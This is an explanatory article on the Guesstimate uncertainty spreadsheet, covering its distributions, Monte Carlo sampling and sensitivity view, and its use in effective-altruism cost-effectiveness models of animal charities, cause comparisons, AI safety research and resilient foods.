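# Guesstimate: a spreadsheet for uncertain estimates and its use in effective altruism

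## What Guesstimate is and how to build a model in it

Guesstimate is a free spreadsheet that runs in a web browser. Its main difference from Excel or Google Sheets is that a cell can hold a range of values instead of a single number. Someone who expects a project to take between 5 and 10 weeks types "5 to 10", and Guesstimate carries that uncertainty into every cell that depends on the project's length. The web developer Ozzie Gooen released the program as a public beta on 30 December 2015. His nonprofit, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), runs it today.

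Gooen announced Guesstimate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most per unit of money or time. People in the movement often need figures that nobody has measured, so they make Fermi estimates, which are rough figures reached by splitting an unknown quantity into parts that someone can guess one at a time. In the textbook example, a person with no list of a city's piano tuners estimates how many there are from the number of pianos in the city and the number that one tuner looks after.

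The launch post, Gooen's *Guesstimate* (2015), explains that effective altruists want to maximise expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Their estimates of it often have several very uncertain inputs, but they rarely worked out how uncertain the answer was. The software for doing this was mostly expensive Excel plugins and statistical programming packages, which took a long time to learn and made models awkward to share. About eight months before the launch, Gooen concluded that browser technology had become good enough for such a tool, and about four months later he quit his job to build it. The code was open from the start. Boing Boing's *Guesstimate*, a news item of 31 December 2015, already links to the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, alter and resell the software if they keep the copyright notice.

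Guesstimate has always had uses outside charity. In *A new data journalism tool*, a January 2016 interview on Online Journalism Blog, Gooen listed cost and schedule projections, cloud-server loads, carbon emissions and, to his surprise, parenting. According to Guesstimate's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the most common users are small companies forecasting their costs, and the most popular model estimates how long it takes to get ready for preschool.

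### Cells, links and inputs

A model is a grid. Double-clicking an empty square creates a cell with a name, a value and an optional description for sources and reasoning. Typing an equals sign makes every other cell show a short letter code, and clicking a cell inserts its code into the formula. Arrows run from each cell to the cells that use it. In the tutorial *Guesstimate* (2023), the EA Forum user brook lists two advantages over an ordinary spreadsheet: these visible links and the program's handling of uncertainty. The arrows become tangled in large models, and brook advises giving each part of the problem its own area of the grid or its own model.

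A cell accepts five kinds of entry, which Guesstimate's *Input Types*, a page of the program's documentation, describes in turn:

| Entry | What the cell then holds |
|---|---|
| 7000 | An exact value |
| 100 to 400 | A range, which the program turns into a distribution |
| 1 of 5 | An uncertain proportion between 0 and 1, centred on 0.2 |
| 9.8, 17, 12, 34 | Pasted data, used as they stand |
| =AB*CD | A formula that refers to other cells |

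Users can enter a proportion as counts, such as "1 of 5" or "200 of 1000". Guesstimate represents both with a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to the interval from 0 to 1, and makes the curve narrower as the numbers grow. A beta distribution with parameters 1 and 4 has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.16. With parameters 200 and 800, the mean is the same but the standard deviation falls to 0.013. A person who has seen one success in five attempts can therefore enter "1 of 5" and get a wide curve that reflects how weak the evidence is.

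Guesstimate doesn't track units, so an author can multiply a cost per household by a number of people without getting a warning. Descriptive names like "healthy years gained per person reached" help authors avoid such mistakes. Anyone can open a public model and change its numbers to see how the results change, but only the owner can save changes to it.

### From a range to a distribution

Guesstimate calls a range such as "100 to 400" a confidence interval. Statisticians use that term only for a range computed from data by a procedure with a known success rate. In Guesstimate, it usually means that the estimator thinks there is a 90% chance the true value lies between the two numbers, a 5% chance it is lower and a 5% chance it is higher. These percentages don't specify how likely each value inside or outside the range is. A distribution does, and Guesstimate has three for this purpose.

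The normal distribution is the symmetrical bell curve. Its mean is halfway between the two ends of the range, and its standard deviation is (high − low)/3.29, because the middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide (1.645 on each side of the mean). The uniform distribution makes every value in the range equally likely and excludes everything outside it, so the typed numbers become absolute limits instead of the ends of a 90% range.

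The lognormal distribution is for quantities that must be positive and might turn out very large. It has a long right tail, and its logarithm follows the normal curve, so the calculation is the one above carried out on logarithms:

μ = (ln low + ln high)/2

σ = (ln high − ln low)/3.29

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the quantity's logarithm. The quantity's median is e^μ, which equals the square root of low times high. Its mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), which is always above the median because the long tail raises it.

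The choice between a normal and a lognormal distribution hardly matters for a narrow range. In the documentation's example of 85,000 to 150,000 pianos in Boston, the normal distribution has a mean of 117,500 and the lognormal has a mean of about 114,600. When the top of the range is ten times the bottom, the normal mean is more than a third higher than the lognormal mean.

Guesstimate launched without the lognormal option. In a January 2016 LessWrong discussion titled *Link*, one commenter welcomed a tool that made people admit their uncertainty, but objected that it treated everything as normally distributed, when many real quantities have a minimum or maximum and a normal distribution has neither. Another replied that more distributions would be easy to program but hard to present without making the product worse. Gooen had already told effective altruists that adding distributions was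 his first priority after stability. Guesstimate's *4/5/2016 Updates* (2016) list the lognormal among the new features, along with pasted data and less common distributions that users enter by formula.

It is harder to establish which of the three shapes Guesstimate gives a newly typed range. *Input Types* explains when to use each but doesn't name a default. Gooen advises choosing the lognormal for any estimated quantity that cannot be negative. Squiggle, the estimation language that QURI built later, treats a range as lognormal by default. In Guesstimate, it is prudent to check the shape of every range and set it by hand.

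### Sampling, and a worked example

When inputs are distributions, exact formulas exist for only a few calculations, such as the sum of two normal distributions, so Guesstimate uses Monte Carlo simulation for all of them. It draws many random values for each input and does the calculation once for each draw. Guesstimate's *Monte Carlo Simulations* gives the number of draws as 5,000 for each uncertain cell, a compromise between precision and speed.

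Suppose a charity reaches between 100 and 400 people for every $1,000 it spends, and each of them gains between 0.01 and 0.1 years of healthy life. A user makes one cell for each range, sets both to lognormal, and multiplies them in a third cell. Guesstimate draws 5,000 values for each of the first two cells and multiplies them in pairs. If the first draws are 180 people and 0.02 years, the first value in the third cell is 3.6 healthy years. If the next are 310 people and 0.05 years, the next value is 15.5. The third cell then holds 5,000 products, and a fourth cell that refers to it would use them in the same order.

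This case is simple enough to check by hand. The logarithms of independent lognormal quantities add, and so do their variances:

σ₁ = ln(400/100)/3.29 = 0.42

σ₂ = ln(0.1/0.01)/3.29 = 0.70

σ = √(0.42² + 0.70²) = 0.82

The median is 200 × 0.0316, or 6.3 healthy years per $1,000. The mean is 8.8, and the 90% range runs from about 1.6 to 24. With 5,000 samples, the simulated mean is typically within about 0.1 of the exact mean, which is accurate enough here. However, an event with a one in ten thousand chance might not appear in the samples.

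Without such a tool, many people would multiply the low ends together and the high ends together, and get 1 to 40. Gooen calls this "quite incorrect" in a passage of his launch text reproduced in FlowingData's *An uncertain spreadsheet for estimates* (2016). The extremes seldom coincide. Each input has a 5% chance of exceeding its upper end, so if the inputs are independent, the chance that both do is one in 400. The range from 1 to 40 covers nearly 98% of the possibilities, so presenting it as a 90% range overstates the uncertainty. Each additional factor makes the overstatement worse.

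Gooen is equally critical of the other common shortcut, replacing every unknown with its mean, but this shortcut gives the right average when the model multiplies independent inputs. The mean of their product equals the product of their means, whatever the shape of their distributions. *Making better estimates with scarce information*, a post on the EA Forum, calculates the fuel cost of a car trip with full distributions and again with their means, and gets $49.18 both times. In the charity example, multiplying the means, 218.6 people and 0.0404 years, again gives 8.8. The shortcut does lose the range, which may be what the reader most needs.

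It fails for division. A donor who wants the cost of one healthy year might divide $1,000 by 8.8 and get $113. The mean cost across all the samples is about $221, nearly twice as much, because in some samples $1,000 buys only a year or two, and those high costs pull up the average.

Choosing the wrong shape can distort the result substantially. If the second input is normal instead of lognormal, about 2% of its values fall below zero, which implies that the charity sometimes shortens healthy life, something the author never meant to suggest. The mean of the result also rises from 8.8 to about 12. The error isn't visible on the grid because both ends of the range are still what the author typed.

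Under each cell's name, Guesstimate displays a mean and a range that it labels 90% but that should contain 95% of the samples. According to Guesstimate's *Interpreting Your Results*, the program discards the lowest 5% of the samples below the mean and the highest 5% of those above it, which together make up 5% of all samples. For the charity example, this gives a range of about 1.4 to 36, while the true 90% range is 1.6 to 24. Guesstimate's *4/26/2016 Updates* (2016) introduced this kind of range to replace a single ± figure, which misled people when the two sides were very unequal. The new range always contains the mean, which an ordinary 90% range may not do. For example, if a lognormal's 95th percentile is more than about 50,000 times its 5th, its mean lies above the 95th percentile. Users can find the true 5th and 95th percentiles by opening the cell and reading its table.

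### Inputs that rise and fall together

All of this assumed that the two inputs were independent, and Guesstimate assumes the same of any two ranges that an author types in. One commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, considered this a nearly fatal flaw. The commenter argued that Monte Carlo pricing software had helped set off the 2008 financial crisis by treating mortgage defaults as much less correlated than they were, and that a simulation that does not show its sensitivity to correlation is "essentially useless". The commenter was criticizing one of Guesstimate's own example models, which put the capital lost in failed start-ups at $22 billion to $39 billion. Its inputs included the number of deals at each funding stage and the money raised per deal, and all of them depend on how well venture capital is doing that year. The commenter said losses could be ten times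 larger in a bad year.

Gooen conceded most of the point. Users could not set a correlation directly. This was probably the feature he most wanted to add, but it would have taken too much work. They could instead make two cells depend on a third. If "number of deals" and "money per deal" are both formulas that include a cell for the state of the market, a sample with a weak market lowers both, because the program carries each sample through the whole model in order. He called this method somewhat hacky where no natural common cause exists, and recommended more powerful tools for decisions worth millions that involve hundreds of variables.

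In the charity example, if ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two inputs, the variance of the result's logarithm is σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂. The median stays at 6.3 whatever ρ is. With perfect correlation, the mean rises to 11.9 and the 90% range becomes 1 to 40, the same range as multiplying the endpoints gives, because the inputs now reach their extremes together. With ρ at 0.5, the mean is 10.2 and the range is 1.3 to 32. The correlation can also be negative, since a charity that spreads its money thinly may reach more people but do less for each. With ρ at −0.5, the mean drops to 7.6 and the range narrows to 2.3 to 17.

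"Useless" therefore looks too strong for a small model like this one, where ignoring even a perfect correlation understates the mean by about a quarter. The objection is stronger against models that add up many items, because independent errors partly cancel in a sum. The total of ten similar, independent costs has a relative spread about a third as wide as that of each cost alone. If the ten costs all move together, nothing cancels, and a model that treats them as independent gives too narrow a range.

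Users can also bring in a correlation by importing a file of samples in a format called SLURP. According to Guesstimate's *SIPS and SLURPS*, the format preserves the relationships between quantities through the order of their samples. This helps only users who already have another program to produce the samples.

### Finding the input most worth refining

When a result is very uncertain, sensitivity analysis can show where better information would help most by finding which inputs account for most of the uncertainty. Gooen planned a sensitivity feature at launch and added it in May 2016. When a user selects a result and opens its sensitivity view, every related cell shows a small scatter plot with that cell's samples on the horizontal axis and the result's samples on the vertical axis. A tight, sloping band means that much of the result's spread comes from that input, while a shapeless cloud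 means that the input hardly affects the result. Each plot also shows r², the share of the result's variance accounted for by a straight line fitted through the points (Guesstimate, *5/17/2016 Updates*, 2016).

In the charity example, r² would be about 0.67 for healthy years per person and 0.20 for people reached. If the charity audited its books and found that it reached exactly 200 people per $1,000, the 90% range for the result would narrow only from 1.6–24 to 2–20. If a trial instead showed that the gain per person was exactly the median estimate, the range would narrow to 3.2–12.6. The trial is therefore the better first use of research money, unless it costs far more than the audit.

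Guesstimate's *Analysis Mode* demonstrates the view on a model of Boston's piano tuners, whose result ranges from 190 to 2,400. The input "Proportion of Singles with Pianos" has the scatter plot with the highest correlation, so it is the first guess to replace with data. The plots also help check the model's logic. More pianos should mean more tuners, so if the points slope downwards, a formula is probably wrong.

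The method can only rank uncertainty that the author has put into the model. An input entered as a plain number has no spread, so its r² is zero, however uncertain the number is. When Gooen launched the program, he included a model of a British politician's influence, adapted from an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A reader remarked that its final range seemed much too narrow, and Gooen agreed that it looked narrow. Two of the inputs, the fraction of spending that policy determines and the politician's share of the influence over it, appeared to be single numbers, so a sensitivity plot would not have identified either as a source of uncertainty.

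## Estimating what a charity achieves

Models of real charities work like the invented example of people reached and healthy years gained, but they need more steps between spending and results. The modeller estimates what the charity spends on a programme, what the programme produces (such as leaflets or promises from companies) and how much good each output does. The modeller also decides how much of the credit the charity deserves, since other groups may have worked for the same change, or it might have happened anyway. The cost-effectiveness estimate is the good done divided by the spending.

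In a review of The Humane League, Animal Charity Evaluators (2018) described such a model in unusual detail. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) recommends animal charities to donors, and at the time it built its models in Guesstimate. The Humane League presses food companies to treat farmed chickens better and tries to persuade individuals to eat fewer animal products. ACE divided its work in 2018 into five programmes:

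| Programme | Spending | Outputs | Animals spared per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate outreach | $2.8 million | 56–90 policy changes, affecting 10–320 million chickens a year | −10 to 40 |
| Individual outreach | $2.1 million | 400,000–650,000 leaflets, and talks to 4,500–7,000 people | −2 to 0.2 |
| Online ads | $870,000 | 20–32 million clicks | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Communications | $680,000 | 45–65 million social media engagements | No estimate |
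| Research | $150,000 | No estimate | No estimate |

For corporate outreach, ACE had to convert policy changes into a number of animals spared. It considered how many animals the policies covered, how much other groups had contributed, how much sooner the change came, and what proportion of the suffering it removed. Hens freed from cages still live on farms, so ACE counted a 10% improvement in the welfare of ten hens as one hen spared.

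Suppose a campaign costs $2 million and wins pledges that cover 10 million hens. Suppose also that companies keep 75% of their pledges, the campaign brings the change forward by two years, the charity deserves 40% of the credit, and leaving the cage removes 5% of a hen's suffering. The charity then prevents the equivalent of 10 million × 0.75 × 2 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 300,000 hen-years of suffering, or 0.15 per dollar. ACE used the 75% and 5% figures in 2017, and the other numbers are invented. An error of a factor of two in any one of these numbers throws the result off by the same factor.

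The welfare gain is the only input that could be negative. Cage-free hens can perch, forage and bathe in dust, but all nine experts whom the funder Open Philanthropy interviewed expected significantly more hens to die after the switch. If the author enters the gain as −2% to 12% instead of 5%, the result ranges from −0.06 to 0.36 hen-years per dollar. A charity that ACE had recommended since 2012 could therefore have a range starting below zero. ACE warned readers that such a range did not mean harm was as likely as benefit.

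The range for individual outreach is mostly negative for a different reason. ACE based the range on its estimate for leafleting, which relied on a pooled analysis of several studies. People in those studies who received leaflets ate slightly more animal products, although the result was also compatible with no effect. ACE still thought the charity's individual outreach probably helped animals overall, because the model left out the outreach's contribution to building a movement.

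ACE weighted the three estimates by spending and arrived at −6 to 13 animals spared per dollar, or −2 to 7 years of farmed life. Guesstimate draws new samples each time someone opens a model, so ACE ran the calculation five times and rounded until the results agreed.

### Tracing the inputs

The 2017 model of the same charity was harder to check. One cell gave a range of −52 to 340 farmed animals spared per dollar of campaign spending. A commenter who worked at the Sentience Institute, a research group, followed the arrows back to find out why and reached a note saying that The Humane League had not supplied the number of animals its cage-free campaigns affected. ACE had roughly based its figure on other groups' estimates and tried to allow for The Humane League's larger resources, but the note did not give the calculation.

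This looks like a bigger issue than the commenter thought, because the number of animals multiplies everything that follows, and nobody outside ACE could tell whether 340 was ten times too high. ACE's research director agreed that some of the 2017 models contained too little information, and said the 2018 reviews would come with a separate library explaining the recurring figures.

Comparing estimates from different years is another useful check. Avi Norowitz copied three years of ACE's models into one spreadsheet to find out why The Humane League's corporate campaigns appeared to have become so much less effective, falling from about 57 years of suffering spared per dollar in 2016 to about 7 in 2017. ACE had changed two assumptions. It had previously assumed that all companies would keep their pledges, but now put the chance at 75%, and it had cut the welfare gain from leaving a cage from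 about 10% to about 5%. If all the benefit came from cage-free pledges, these two changes alone would reduce the estimate from 57 to about 21. A donor comparing only the two results would have blamed the charity for the decline, although part of it came from ACE's new assumptions.

Norowitz attributed the rest to spending, which had grown much faster than the benefits. That may not have been a failure either. American companies made an exceptional number of cage-free pledges in 2016 after more than a decade of preparatory work, but the model did not include the cost of that work in the 2016 figures. It also counted each pledge's full benefit in the year it was made, although charities would have to spend more later to make companies comply.

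### The dispute with John Halstead

In September 2018 John Halstead, one of seven outside consultants on ACE's evaluations that year, published a critique of its research. He argued that ACE's research on corporate campaigns was poor, and that these campaigns accounted for nearly all the good in its models, including about 90% for The Humane League and more than 90% for Animal Equality, another recommended charity. He concluded that ACE gave donors little reason to believe that its recommended charities improved animal welfare.

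ACE accepted that its report on corporate campaigns was flawed and withdrew it, along with three other old reports, but it rejected John Halstead's percentages for the campaigns' share of each charity's impact. Halstead had multiplied each programme's spending by its mean effect per dollar. In *ACE's Response to John Halstead* (2018), Toni Adleberg instead divided spending on corporate campaigns by spending on all the programmes in the model. This gave 63% for The Humane League (49% of the budget out of a modelled 78%) and 36% for Animal Equality. Halstead replied that Animal Equality's other programmes had negative mean effects in ACE's own model, so he didn't see how they could supply 64% of its impact.

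Adleberg conceded that stopping at spending shares was "not ideal", but objected that Halstead's method ignored the distributions. If two programmes had equal budgets and equally wide ranges, but one had a mean close to zero, his method would attribute 99% of the impact to the other. She suggested using Guesstimate's sensitivity view, which shows how much of the result's uncertainty comes from each input.

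A small example shows where each side was right. A charity splits its money equally between two programmes whose effects each follow a normal distribution.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Animals spared per dollar, 90% range | −20 to 20 | 2 to 6 |
| Share of spending | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the expected good | 0% | 100% |
| Share of the variance | 99% | 1% |

Overall, the charity spares an average of 2 animals per dollar, with a 90% range of −8 to 12. Stopping A and saving the money would not change the expected number of animals spared, while stopping B would reduce it to zero. Halstead wanted to know which programme the case for the charity depended on, and his method correctly identifies B. The sensitivity view identifies A, the programme to study first to narrow the range. The spending share doesn't help with either question, because it would still be 50% if B did a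 thousand times as much good.

Halstead's percentages become awkward when some programmes have negative means. If A's mean were −1, the charity would spare 1.5 animals per dollar on average, and B would account for 133% of that. Stating how far the total would fall without B is clearer.

For The Humane League, corporate outreach also came first in the sensitivity view, so ACE's preferred method gave no reason to doubt Halstead's. For Animal Equality, first place alternated between corporate and grassroots outreach as Guesstimate drew new samples. With 5,000 samples, r² normally stays within about two percentage points of its true value, so either the two programmes were almost tied or a few extreme draws dominated the result. Either way, the ranking was too unstable to settle a disagreement.

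### How much weight ACE gives its estimates

ACE's main defence was that Halstead had overstated how much the estimates mattered. They were one of seven criteria, and they measured what a charity had achieved on average over the past year, while donors need to know what an extra dollar will do. Adleberg gave the example of a charity whose director is caught embezzling. Its past work might have been excellent, but new donations would be a bad idea. ACE had also recommended the Good Food Institute, which works on long-term changes to the food system, without publishing a numerical estimate for it.

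One commenter replied that the criteria multiply rather than add. If a charity's programmes achieve nothing, good leadership cannot make donations to it worthwhile, so a successful attack on the evidence for the programmes is nearly decisive. This argument is strong against reviewers who treat the criteria as separate merits. It is weaker against ACE's claim that some programmes do good that the model omits, though ACE then has to argue for that good in another way.

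Readers noticed ACE's numbers first. The commenter from the Sentience Institute admitted to having quoted ACE's estimates at events for a local group, and almost nothing else from its reviews. ACE had worried about this for years. In *ACE Highlight*, an article on its use of these estimates, it advised people not to choose charities on the estimates alone. It had switched from single numbers to ranges in 2016 partly to discourage such readings. While planning the switch, ACE suggested that a difference between two charities would be significant evidence if their ranges didn't overlap, but ranges as wide as −6 to 13 would almost always overlap.

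In 2023 ACE switched to scoring charities' achievements from 1 to 7 and weighting the scores by spending, so a charity could lower its score by getting the same results for less money. ACE acknowledged the fault and returned in 2024 to dividing impact by cost. It now uses suffering-adjusted days, a unit developed by the charity incubator Ambitious Impact that combines the length and intensity of suffering with a species' capacity to suffer. In 2025 it made quick estimates of this kind to help narrow 43 applicants to 12, as it explained in *Announcing the Animal Charities Under Evaluation in 2025*. According to a comment on *Announcing ACE's 2025 Charity Recommendations*, ACE demands more certainty of the charities it recommends than of those it gives grants to, and is wary of short track records and of small chances of very large benefits.

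The new ranges understate uncertainty when a doubtful input is entered as a single number, a weakness that a reader had already found in two inputs to Gooen's model of a British politician's influence. In 2025 ACE estimated that The Humane League's cage-free work averted 17 to 351 suffering-adjusted days per dollar. For a project that helps shrimp farms stun their animals before slaughter, the range was 42 to 52. ACE knew fairly well how many shrimp the project reached, and it entered the suffering averted per shrimp as a single number, although that number is extremely uncertain. In *My answers to Animal Charity Evaluators' questions about cost-effectiveness analyses* (2025), Vasco Grilo estimated the good that the same charity does per dollar using two sets of weights for the intensity of pain, his own and Ambitious Impact's. His weights gave a result about 1,300 times higher.

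Gooen responded to the criticism of the politician model by saying that the spreadsheet had already exposed something that was not obvious in the original article. He had a point, since a plain number is easy to spot on the grid. Using a plain number instead of a range can also make the result's range much narrower. If a model multiplies two inputs whose ranges each span a factor of four, the top of the result's 90% range is about 7 times the bottom. Replacing a third, fixed input with a range of 0.1 to 1 raises that to about 21 times.

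### Comparing different causes

ACE compared charities with similar aims, whereas the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a volunteer research group that ran from January to May 2017, tried to find the best use of £10,000 across all causes. Four of its nine original members had dropped out by the end. Tom Sittler and Jacob L recount in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* (2017) that they eventually chose four organisations, including an AI safety institute, and that the team modelled each one in the last few weeks. The money went to 80,000 Hours.

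A team member reported that the four cost-effectiveness estimates differed by two orders of magnitude. A gap that large can justify a choice even if each estimate is very rough. Suppose the highest and lowest estimates have medians 100 times apart, and each is lognormal with a 90% range spanning a factor of 1,000. If their errors are independent, the option with the higher estimate has a 94% chance of being better. But the errors are unlikely to be independent when one small team builds all the models and uses the same moral judgements in each. Sittler and Jacob L themselves called the models extremely speculative.

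They still considered them the project's most useful research. Discussions improved when members had to say which input they would change, and Jacob thought a single six-hour session on the final inputs might have been as valuable as the first few weeks. But the two leaders alone spent about 800 hours on the exercise, which would have earned them about £6,000 at the minimum wage of the time.

Comparing charities that help people with charities that help chickens requires even bolder assumptions. Clare and Goth worked at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. In *How good is The Humane League compared to the Against Malaria Foundation?* (2020), they used an ordinary spreadsheet and a Guesstimate model to compare cage-free campaigns with bed net distribution. They assumed that only pleasure and suffering matter, that chickens' experiences count morally, and that equal experiences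 count equally in any species.

The model estimates the effect of a dollar given to The Humane League by multiplying the hen-years moved out of cages by the improvement in each hen's life and by the moral weight of a chicken, meaning how much its experience counts relative to a human's. Founders Pledge had earlier estimated 10 hen-years per dollar, while Saulius Šimčikas of the research organisation Rethink Priorities had put the median at 54 in 2019. Clare and Goth chose 30. The moral weight was far more uncertain, and they gave each order of magnitude from one-tenth to one ten-thousandth a probability above 10%.

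The Guesstimate results depend heavily on which summary statistic is used. Founders Pledge reported that The Humane League was more than 100 times as cost-effective in expectation but only 2 to 4 times in the median case, with a 71% chance of being more cost-effective at all. Most of the expected value comes from a minority of samples in which chickens matter a great deal or cages cause extreme suffering. The mean moral weight was about 0.03, roughly ten times the median.

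Clare and Goth did not regard this as strong evidence. The results changed when they refreshed the page, and they had to "fudge" the ends of some ranges because no available distribution matched their beliefs. They trusted the ordinary spreadsheet more, since it shows which assumptions favour which charity without assigning them probabilities. In the spreadsheet, The Humane League generally comes out ahead if a human's well-being counts less than 300 times as much as a chicken's, and the Against Malaria Foundation generally does if a human's counts more than 10,000 times as much. They thought it at least 50% likely that the true ratio lay between these figures, where the ranking is unclear. In a 2024 forum thread on why people had shifted their giving between animal welfare and global health, one donor nevertheless cited a ratio of 926 to 1, which they had derived from the model, among the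 reasons for supporting animal charities.

### When ranges change the answer

Someone who cares only about the expected good often doesn't need a simulation, because multiplying the means of independent inputs gives the correct mean. For this reason, Grilo has largely stopped using Monte Carlo simulation and advised ACE to concentrate on getting the means right. An estimator still needs the range to find the mean, because the most likely value and the median can both differ from it. If a campaign brings a reform forward by 3 to 30 years and the distribution is lognormal, the median is 9.5 years but the mean is 12.1.

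Division is the main exception, as with the cost of a healthy year, and charity models often divide by an uncertain cost. Suppose that helping one person costs between $50 and $200, with a lognormal distribution. Dividing $1,000 by the mean cost of $109 gives 9.1 people helped. The true mean is 10.9, or 19% more, because low costs add more people than high costs take away. For a lognormal cost, the ratio between the correct figure and this shortcut is e^(σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the cost's logarithm, so the error grows quickly as the range widens. In *Making better estimates with scarce information*, the shortcut is 4.3% too low when the top of the range is twice the bottom, and 39% too low when it is ten times the bottom. Grilo recommends simulating the cost alone in such cases, and suggests Guesstimate for the simpler distributions.

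Uncertainty also matters when the author has other evidence about what similar charities usually achieve, because a surprisingly high estimate is more likely to be a mistake if it comes from a weak model than from a strong one. One standard method, which Grilo describes, averages the usual figure and the new estimate, weighting each by one divided by its variance. Suppose similar charities spare 1 animal per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a new model gives a mean of 10. If the model's standard deviation is also 1, the combined estimate is 5.5 animals per dollar. If the model's standard deviation is 3, the combined estimate is 1.9.

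## Estimating AI risk and the value of preventing catastrophes

Nobody can count the catastrophes that a charity's work prevented, so estimates of what prevention is worth rest almost entirely on judgement. They usually multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the fraction of that risk that more work would remove and by the value of what would be saved, then divide by the cost of the work. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction this century, and another $1 billion of safety research would remove a fiftieth of that risk. The risk would fall by 0.1 percentage points. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the research would save 8 million lives in expectation, at a cost of $125 each. If future generations count too, the benefit could be millions of times larger.

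Some researchers have modelled only the first step of this calculation, the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. Barrett and Baum (2017) mapped the main ways an AI far more intelligent than humans could cause one, and the interactive model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* lets readers explore their own assumptions about the danger. The Guesstimate models of AI described below all take the likelihood of a catastrophe as an input and estimate how much it is worth paying to reduce it.

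### AI safety research

One reader replied to Guesstimate's launch announcement with a model of how much one more AI safety researcher would lower the risk of extinction. It adapted a model by the Global Priorities Project, a research group within effective altruism. The group's framework multiplies the probability that AI causes extinction by the share of bad outcomes that doubling research would avert, then divides by the number of researchers in the field when advanced AI arrives. A further factor accounts for whether a newcomer displaces other researchers or attracts more of them. For illustration, with a 10% risk, a 25% reduction from doubling and a field of 1,000 people, each extra researcher lowers the risk by 1 in 40,000. The reader invited others to post their own estimates, but nobody in the thread did.

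The framework's focus on additional research matters because an extra researcher may contribute less than the average one. A later estimate, *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, gave the whole field a 10% chance of averting disaster and divided that by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would. If 500 people had a 7% chance, the next 500 would add 0.006 percentage points each, less than the average of 0.01. Another commenter thought this objection was nitpicky, since the field was still much smaller than that.

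The Oxford Prioritisation Project built a more detailed model in 2017, when it was choosing where to give its £10,000. It estimated the value of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how to make very capable AI safe. For the chance that MIRI would solve its research agenda, the team used a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 45, which has a mean of 18% and a 90% range of about 10% to 27%. In the comments on *A model of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a critic questioned a related figure of 1% a year, which the team had admitted was "pretty made up", and asked why it shouldn't be one in a million. A defender replied that researchers solve the problems they set themselves far more often than that. The critic wasn't persuaded and compared the agenda to the Poincaré conjecture, which took mathematicians about a century to prove.

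The team's mean is 180,000 times the critic's figure, while the top of the team's range is less than three times the bottom. The range was surely too narrow to represent what reasonable people believed. But a donor who thought the critic had an even chance of being right would only halve the estimate, from 18% to about 9%.

Another commenter considered all of this trivial compared with the number of people who might ever live. The model's upper bound was about ten orders of magnitude below the most conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The commenter thought the model should assign at least a 0.1% chance to more than 10⁵⁰ human life-years, which would add at least 10⁴⁷ life-years to the mean regardless of the rest of the distribution.

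Sittler and Jacob L believed that few people read the project's models, though MIRI's newsletter mentioned them. Later in 2017, David Denkenberger reused part of the project's AI work in his own spreadsheet, in which a dollar of AI safety spending lowered the risk of existential catastrophe by 8 × 10⁻¹² on average. At that rate, $1 billion would lower it by 0.8 percentage points. He later found that the model allowed negative probabilities of catastrophe. Removing these and using better-behaved distributions doubled the estimated value of AI safety work.

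### Foods for global catastrophes

Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people if smoke from a nuclear war or ash from a volcano blocks the sun for years. Possible foods include mushrooms, bacteria that digest natural gas, and protein extracted from leaves. *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2018) compares preparing such foods with AI safety research. It measures both by the percentage of humanity's long-term potential that they would save. This avoids having to estimate how many people might ever live, because that number would multiply both sides of the comparison and cancel out.

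He sent a survey to 31 researchers on global catastrophes and received seven replies, including his own. The table combines their mean answers with his estimates of how often the catastrophes happen. He expected the preparations to remain useful for about 20 years. The last row is the product of the others.

| | Full-scale nuclear war | 10% fall in world food production |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | About 1% | 3% |
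| Long-term potential lost if it happens | 17% | 5% |
| Share of that loss that $100 million would prevent | 17% | 25% |
| Potential saved over 20 years | 0.6% | 0.75% |

Food shortfalls thus matter about as much as nuclear war in this model, because they happen more often. Anders Sandberg, who studied catastrophic risks at Oxford, built his own version and rated work on the shortfalls about 100 times less cost-effective than work on nuclear war. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long Term Cost-effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, later published a journal version. By then the researcher Nuño Sempere had put his own numbers into the 2018 model for *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), a review of groups that work on the long-term future. Their confidence that foods beat AI safety varied widely:

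| | The next dollar | The 100-millionth dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Denkenberger, 2018 | 95% | 60% |
| Sandberg, 2018 | About 100% | 80% |
| Journal version, 2022 | 98% | 84% |
| Sempere, 2021 | 50% | 15% |

In 2018 Denkenberger also reported that the next dollar spent on foods was on average 300 times as cost-effective as a dollar spent on AI safety, and that the 100-millionth dollar was 3 times as cost-effective. The difference between the two ratios comes entirely from his assumption that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent. Less than $1 million had gone into the work, so the next dollar had to be about 100 times as valuable as the 100-millionth. The 95% figure, which his results section also gives as 90%, therefore depends heavily on this rule of thumb.

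Sandberg's confidence was higher because his distributions were narrower, not because he thought better of the foods; his mean was similar. If one option's median is ten times the other's, and the 90% range for the ratio between them spans a factor of 10,000, the first option has a 79% chance of being better. If the range spans only a factor of 100, the chance is 95%.

Commenters on the 2018 post questioned several inputs. One pointed out that the top of Denkenberger's range for nuclear war, 7% a year, would mean a war about every 14 years, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of nuclear war since 1945. Denkenberger agreed that this history would rule out the top of the range, but thought the conclusion would still hold. Even if foods were 100 times less effective than he believed, there would still be about a 60% chance that the next dollar would do more good spent on them than on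 AI safety.

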